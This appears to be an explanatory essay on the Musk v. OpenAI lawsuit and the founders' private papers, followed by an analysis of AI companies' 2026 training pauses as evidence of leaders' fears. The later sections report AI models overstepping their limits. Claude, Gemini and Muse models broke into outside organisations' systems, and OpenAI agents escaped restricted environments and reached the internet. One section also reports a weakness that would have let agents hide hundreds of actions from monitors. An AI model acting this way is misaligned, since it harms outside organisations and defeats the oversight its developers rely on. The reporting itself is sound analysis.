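Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and put in $38 million over its first years. He later accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, when he owned a competitor, xAI. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).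 Musk alleged in these claims that the founders had misled a donor and got rich from a charity's assets.

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. Lawyers attach the most useful documents to their filings, which anyone can read unless the judge seals them. Brockman's notes became public this way in January 2026. OpenAI itself published some emails in 2024 to show that Musk had supported a for-profit plan. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages from both sources and marks the ones OpenAI released.

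On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict. For Musk to win, the harm had to have occurred after a cut-off date between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. But OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen, SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported. The verdict form covered only timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported, so the jurors never decided whether anyone had misused a charity.

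Musk said he would appeal. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator about six weeks after the verdict, with Musk's antitrust claims and Altman's harassment counterclaims still pending. In November 2026 OpenAI described the verdict on its website as one "that the court has affirmed", which may mean only that the judge accepted it.

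### Altman's pitch and the founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity, Altman emailed Musk. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

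This is close to the imaginary Ben's argument for joining the race, but it lacks Ben's estimates. Altman didn't say why Google would be more dangerous than his own project, or whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

In June Altman wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement". To reduce conflicts of interest, he wanted the researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built. He also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, then presenting it as a result of his thinking about safety. Musk agreed to everything. A sincere person might expect the letter to carry more weight once the laboratory was running, but it would also make the new laboratory look responsible.

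Altman made his most concrete safety proposal in November. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. The rule would have restricted OpenAI little at the time, because it had no technology to release.

The founders were also thinking about how their mission would sound. Brockman told Musk that he wanted to shift the conversation towards humanity winning, not any one company, and called this "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement and wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The two men exchanged opening paragraphs about benefiting humanity and spreading power widely, but neither version mentioned extinction.

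Musk also insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever other people didn't give. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's count, he eventually gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. His share was therefore less than 5% of the $1 billion.

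Recruitment affected how open OpenAI was. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving away AI research could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should share less as powerful AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". In March Brockman cleared with Musk an answer to a similar question from a magazine's fact-checker. The answer also said that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous technology, but it explained the current openness as best for the world and did not mention recruitment.

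Musk's fear of Google looks genuine. In February 2016 he told Brockman to offer researchers more money because Google's DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman already worked for OpenAI and had only asked him about salaries, so Musk had no need to frighten him.

### The fight over control in 2017 and 2018

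By the summer of 2017 Sutskever expected to need far more computers. On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman a list of what it would take to be "in the business of building safe AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. The list included the best results every year, more chips, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", but no safety research.

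The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser and go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be right. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the campaigners say that nobody cited competition with China when OpenAI began. This fits the emails, which first mention China in July 2017, as an extra argument for a change the founders already wanted.

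The founders disagreed about who would control the new company. Brockman understood that Musk insisted on owning between 50% and 60% of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. According to Zilis's notes, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They also wanted bigger stakes for themselves.

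On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was "truly [his] primary motivation".

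They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which they said was why they had kept quiet about control. They wrote, "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a later report that Altman secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign in certain circumstances in exchange for the chief executive's title.

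The September email is better evidence than anything Altman wrote in 2015, because its authors risked losing their main donor by sending it. But Musk's terms also threatened their own authority and wealth, so founders who cared only about those things might also have refused him. Their admission about money is more convincing, because it embarrassed them and they made it to the two people best placed to use it against them.

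According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk also said during these talks that he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. If that is accurate, he was at least partly concerned with his own descendants. But OpenAI was fighting him in court when it published this, and his emails describe a board that could outvote him.

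In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a plan, in which he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he thought, OpenAI had to try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into controlling AI. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

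Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to the car company, which would fund it as a "cash cow". Musk, who feared that one company would win the AI race, thought this was the only path with any hope of matching Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. According to *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), he told Brockman that he would build a rival inside Tesla, in secret because shareholders wouldn't like it.

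### What Brockman wrote to himself

Brockman also kept notes on his computer, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. In the most famous passage, which Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the passage in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

Other reports differ on the date. Sherwood News gives August 2018, which must be wrong, because Musk had left the board six months earlier. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, dates the passage to just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. In that case Brockman was thinking about making a fortune from an organisation he had just promised to keep charitable. If he wrote it before the talks collapsed on 20 September, he was comparing Musk's for-profit plan with another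 for-profit plan, which is much less damaging. The longer extract in 3DTested suggests that he wrote it before the collapse. In it, Brockman writes that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", the two things they were then negotiating.

Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that at the trial he valued his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the non-profit. In OpenAI's early days, he told a potential donor that he was "personally donating $100,000" but never made the donation, according to *Greg Brockman is talking about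 the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026).

The two sides argued most about a call in September 2017 and a long entry from 6 November. In the notes, a "B-corp" is a for-profit company with a public mission.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What OpenAI says they left out |
|---|---|
| On the call, Musk wanted OpenAI to be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | In the same sentence he asked how to turn it into a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
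| Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had just said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that a non-profit could make him happy |
| Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", since starting a B-corp three months later would make it "a lie" | They were deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying, and never accepted them |
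| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" | Sutskever felt that they morally should not remove Musk, and they kept him on the board |

OpenAI's additions about the call are fair, because Musk plainly wasn't insisting on a pure non-profit, but they help OpenAI less with the November entry. Even in OpenAI's longer version, Brockman writes that "the true answer is that we want him out" and predicts that Musk will "correctly" say they weren't honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that month that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, whereas OpenAI says no one ever lied to him. Lopatto (2026) links the remark about stealing the non-profit to discussions of removing Musk from the board.

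In the same entry, Brockman notes that Musk would not risk his personal fortune or give up on Mars, and asks why not, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. The passage records a conversation with Zilis, so the question may have been hers. Outsiders test AI leaders' stated beliefs against their spending in the same way, and a reader could apply that test to Brockman's $100,000.

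### Sincere fear or a useful story?

One reading of these papers is that the founders feared AI and that this fear shaped OpenAI. It relies on Altman's May 2015 email and his proposed bylaw, Musk's distress about DeepMind, and the refusal to let Musk have absolute control. The best evidence for it is less well known. On the September 2017 call, while discussing what kind of company to set up, Sutskever suggested as its mission "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He was trying to write the danger into the company's purpose, and the only people he could have impressed were Musk and Brockman.

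The other reading is that talk of danger was a way to recruit, raise money or gain control. Its supporters can point to Musk's remark about attracting talent, Brockman's "biggest tool" and the $1 billion question. On the same call Musk said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Brockman testified that the non-profit mission had given OpenAI the moral high ground over competitors such as DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

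These passages show that the founders knew their mission was useful, but it could also have been sincere. A hospital that mentions sick children in its appeals still wants to cure them. In the published emails, none of the founders says anything that would reveal the fear as a pretence, such as that they talked about safety only for the newspapers. Such a message would have helped Musk's lawyers, because it would have made Altman and Brockman look like frauds from the beginning.

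The absence of such a message is modest evidence that the founders were sincere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that insincere founders had a 40% chance of leaving one for the lawyers to find, and sincere founders had no chance of doing so. Finding none would then be about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as likely if the founders were sincere as if they were not.

The founders wrote most often about their fear that Google, or Hassabis, would control AI, and much less about extinction. A permanent AI dictatorship might also count as an existential catastrophe, but people who fear one can easily conclude that they should be in control themselves. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Most likely, fear of AI, especially Google's, helped to start OpenAI and explains its unusual structure, and by 2017 money and control were also affecting its founders' decisions. The evidence of concern about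 extinction is strongest for Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI.

### How far to trust private papers

Private papers are usually better evidence than interviews. The writer has no customers or voters to please, and the recipient often knows enough to notice a lie. Private papers are also written before later events can influence the account, whereas Musk and Altman described 2017 to the jury after years of feuding.

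But private writing can also be a sales pitch. In 2015 Altman wanted money and support from Elon Musk, who was famous for fearing AI, so he had good reason to emphasise safety and the threat from Google. Altman's blog post is some evidence that his own fear was sincere, since he expressed it in public before he made the pitch.

Even a text message can be carefully prepared. In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". Altman asked Zilis what to do, and she advised him not to reply immediately. That evening he showed her a draft that mentioned he had no equity, and then sent it. Brockman wrote his notes for himself, so he had no reader to persuade, but people also use notes to vent or to try out thoughts they later reject. The question about $1 billion is stronger evidence because he confirmed under oath that the money mattered.

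Lawyers also choose what the public sees. Sam Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money can generally only stop giving, unless someone lied to them when they gave. Musk's lawyers therefore needed signs of dishonesty about the non-profit, and had little reason to file a page in which Brockman worried about extinction, if he ever wrote one. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but its reply doesn't mention the $1 billion line. In an earlier ruling the judge rebuked both sides for over-litigating the case, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of ‘Gamesmanship’ in Court*.

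The founders may have discussed ethics in conversations that their emails don't record. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* noted the lack of ethical discussion in such records and concluded that powerful people hardly ever discuss ethics. Another commenter replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and had both met Bostrom in 2015.

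Nearly all the papers about motive are from 2015 to 2018, when Brockman was still wondering about making his first billion dollars. They can't show what he or Altman wants now that OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions.

A verdict for Musk wouldn't have shown what motivated the founders either. The judge said during the trial that existential risk was outside its scope. A founder could also break a promise to a donor out of greed or because he believed that Google would otherwise build advanced AI first.

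## When AI companies have paused or slowed their own work

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory to do this. AI companies have since given up time, and probably revenue, by stopping work on their own models. Decisions like these could be better evidence of leaders' priorities than what they say in interviews.

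### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

In a November 2024 interview, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

Two years later, Amodei (2026) gave a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had once been unsure whether to work on AI at all, but decided that the size of the danger depended on how people built it. He reasoned that a careful company could publish safety methods for its competitors to copy, which would make the world safer than if the company had never existed. Ben, the imaginary founder who joins the race to make it safer, reasons almost exactly this way.

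Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

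In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into both a race towards better safety and a race towards superintelligence. If the best safety standards are still far too low, as thezvi believes, this does more harm than good. Ben at least had estimates of the two effects, but Amodei gives none.

The founders' departure is therefore weak evidence of fear. A researcher who wanted to run his own laboratory would also have left, and Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion when he wrote this account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote in 2016, is better evidence because it came years before he had a company to defend. But the paper is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows an early interest in safety more than a fear of extinction.

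### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

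Anthropic argued in its defence that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Ben could accept this defence, but it leaves little of the original pledge. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may hardly ever have a significant lead. The company made the pledge when its models were too weak for the pledge to matter much, and withdrew it when the models were becoming dangerous. It may have hoped in 2023 that competitors or governments would adopt the same rule. Still, because Anthropic could withdraw the pledge when keeping it became expensive, the pledge was always weak evidence that the company would act on its concern.

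METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, examined part of the first of the new reports in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in that section that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and it gave METR unpublished material to check this. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. That doesn't show that the risk is high, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critics see the material. But the old pledge was supposed to be able to stop a training run, which a critical review cannot do.

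### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it; until 28 August for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model was dangerous |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some high-risk training | Several weeks for the tests; some training was still on hold | Claude models had broken into real computer systems |
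| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher safety standard |

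OpenAI's two-week pause in August affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI later gave the restart date of the largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company was worried about both the July attack and its next model, Astra. On 7 August it had decided that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety policy.

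OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, but it said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. The extra computing is a real expense that will continue after the pause. But OpenAI announced it, so it isn't the kind of unseen safety work that would distinguish Ben from Clara, the imaginary founder who puts herself first.

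Anthropic had a similar problem. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, the earliest in April. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A mistake in an outside contractor's set-up had given them access to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

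Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests for "several weeks" and its own tests only briefly. Stopping these tests doesn't necessarily delay a product, because they are meant to find out how dangerous it is. The training pause is better evidence of sacrifice, but most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

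Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused both companies of paying "lip service" to global safeguards while continuing their own development. The charge is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose largest training run was on hold for part of August, but neither company had stopped for long.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI was using and reached the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

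Outside reviewers found more problems. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

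Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have cost OpenAI more than either of its training pauses, because the model was nearly ready to sell. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions that OpenAI's researchers voiced concerns. OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the new version would have brought. It hasn't published an estimate of that revenue.

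All four of these decisions would also make sense to Ada, the imaginary founder who sees no risk of extinction. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers can damage its own developer's systems, and customers won't want to buy one that ignores its instructions. Ada would stop and repair such an agent, as a car maker would stop a production line after finding faulty brakes.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

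Anthropic's November decision is harder to explain this way. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

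Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new models. The paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes is only about pretraining. These are different measures, since a company can train a model it doesn't sell, or sell finished models while it trains no new ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. He also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

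These fractions overstate the cost if Anthropic's computers are doing other useful work in the meantime. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing. Outsiders also can't see the original timetable. If the model wouldn't have been ready for pretraining in November anyway, Anthropic could be describing an ordinary delay as caution.

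Other measures make this less likely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists several:

- Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead work on making models more capable.
- Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.
- The delay could last longer than six weeks.

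A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that moving researchers showed this was more than a delay. Moving them may well be the most expensive measure, because good AI researchers are scarce and some of these people had been improving the products. But Amodei presents all the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can reverse them.

He also asks less of his own company than he wants the law to require. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends. Ben might do the same, because he would lose his lead if he waited and his competitors didn't. A founder who wanted credit for caution while giving up little might also do this.

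A pause or delay is stronger evidence that a leader fears extinction when no incident prompted it, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 90% of leaders who fear extinction would pause training after their models had broken into somebody's computers, and 80% of other leaders would too, a pause raises a reader's confidence that a leader fears extinction from 50% to only 53%. If 30% of the fearful leaders and 10% of the others would delay a model without any incident, a delay raises that confidence from 50% to 75%.

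The 10% could be too low, though, because Anthropic had already had several incidents that year, and a leader who feared only an expensive cyberattack could have delayed the model to prevent another one.

### What leaders did after endorsing Amodei's proposal

In September Amodei had asked companies to slow down and to let in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic would do in any case. Under his plan, the evaluators can also check what a company is training, and so verify any promise to slow down.

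| Leader | Position in September 2026 | Main known step by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Proposed slowing down and admitting evaluators | Admitted six evaluators and delayed a model |
| Altman | Agreed, and promised to match the evaluator commitment | Signed agreements for short pilot projects with four organisations |
| Hassabis | Called the proposal the right path | Google signed a White House agreement |
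| Musk | Wrote "Dario is right" | xAI signed the same agreement |
| Zuckerberg | Suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down | Meta signed the same agreement |

The agreement in the table is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes using independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Signing it shows very little about what any one leader believes, because companies whose leaders disagree about the danger all signed.

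Anthropic has largely kept its commitment on evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

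*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. This makes the arrangement a fairly credible signal, since a company with something to hide would have more to lose from it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. METR's staff might be able to confirm that pretraining hasn't quietly started before January.

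OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

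thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought their access was nothing like an employee's. They can't use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first project covers one large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed.

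Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly over how they shared information with outsiders, also accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but the published terms do limit access. OpenAI has said it must balance access against security and confidentiality. thezvi thinks Anthropic also falls somewhat short of full employee-like access, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and annoying to provide.

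ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay of its Muse model while implying that the industry-wide slowdown others had called for was unnecessary. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a test. Zuckerberg has long played down fears of an AI takeover, so his decision shows that a leader can delay a model for safety without fearing extinction.

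### Lawsuits, staff and the share sale

Fear of legal liability could explain most of the pauses that followed break-ins. A company that knows its models have attacked outsiders and keeps running them unchanged will struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable care. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

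OpenAI had said only that the projects "also support" its commitments under the voluntary White House agreement, but ITPro also treated this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to accept evaluators. If ITPro is right that California sued in the week OpenAI announced the projects, the lawsuit can't have prompted them, because negotiations were already under way. Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, saw evaluators negotiating over access in the week he left.

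Amodei argues that complying with new AI laws should not shield companies from claims for harm they cause through carelessness. This is some evidence that he isn't just protecting Anthropic from lawsuits, since a chief executive who mainly feared being sued would be more likely to ask for such a shield. But Anthropic may expect to be careful enough to win its cases, and stricter liability would then hurt its competitors more.

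Pressure from staff probably mattered at both companies. OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic was recruiting and keeping people who cared about safety while Jacob Coxon's resignation was still famous. Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic hire. If so, easier hiring may offset some of what Anthropic lost by delaying, which makes the delay less of a sacrifice and weaker evidence of fear.

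Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. If he had meant the delay to advertise how powerful Anthropic's models were, announcing it before the sale would have worked better. A cynic could reply that he waited because bad news would have lowered the price. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently", so it isn't clear whether the decision came before the sale.

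The founders had agreed not to sell their shares for months, so any fall in the price after the announcement would have reduced their wealth on paper. This counts a little in favour of sincerity. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when something has forced it to act.

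### Why a company's decision is not its founder's choice

Amodei can't do whatever he likes with Anthropic. The seven founders together own about a tenth of it, and since November anyone has been able to buy shares. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, so he probably has more freedom to slow down than most heads of listed companies. But a board can replace a chief executive who gives up too much profit. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Investors also influenced the outcome.

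Altman's promise of access for evaluators shows how far a company's decisions can depart from its leader's words. Balesni said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating over access at all when Altman had already promised it publicly, and nobody had a good answer. It is unclear from the published terms whether Altman meant the promise and his lawyers and security staff weakened it, whether he never intended to keep it, or whether he didn't think about what it would involve.

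Hassabis has even less control, because he runs a subsidiary. Six days after Amodei's September essay, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Hassabis may not have been free to decide when Google told the public, so the four-month delay may not be evidence against his support for a more careful industry.

Companies can also be more cautious than their founders. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, safety and security staff are expected to pause a model's activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and Altman might not hear about the pause until afterwards. Governments can stop work too. According to a 2026 PBS headline, Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, but obeying a directive shows little about what Amodei fears.

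Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its actions reflect his wishes more closely than the other companies' actions reflect their leaders' wishes. The delay of Muse is therefore better evidence of what he wanted than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is of what Altman wanted. Yet Zuckerberg, unlike the other leaders, thinks the industry doesn't need to slow down.

An observer could separate a founder's wishes from a company's circumstances by asking what the founder would choose if competitors had to do the same. thezvi, repeating a request from the writer Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant took part. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. A universal pause would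 remove only the first. The other two suggest that he would keep building AI even if he could stop everyone, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.
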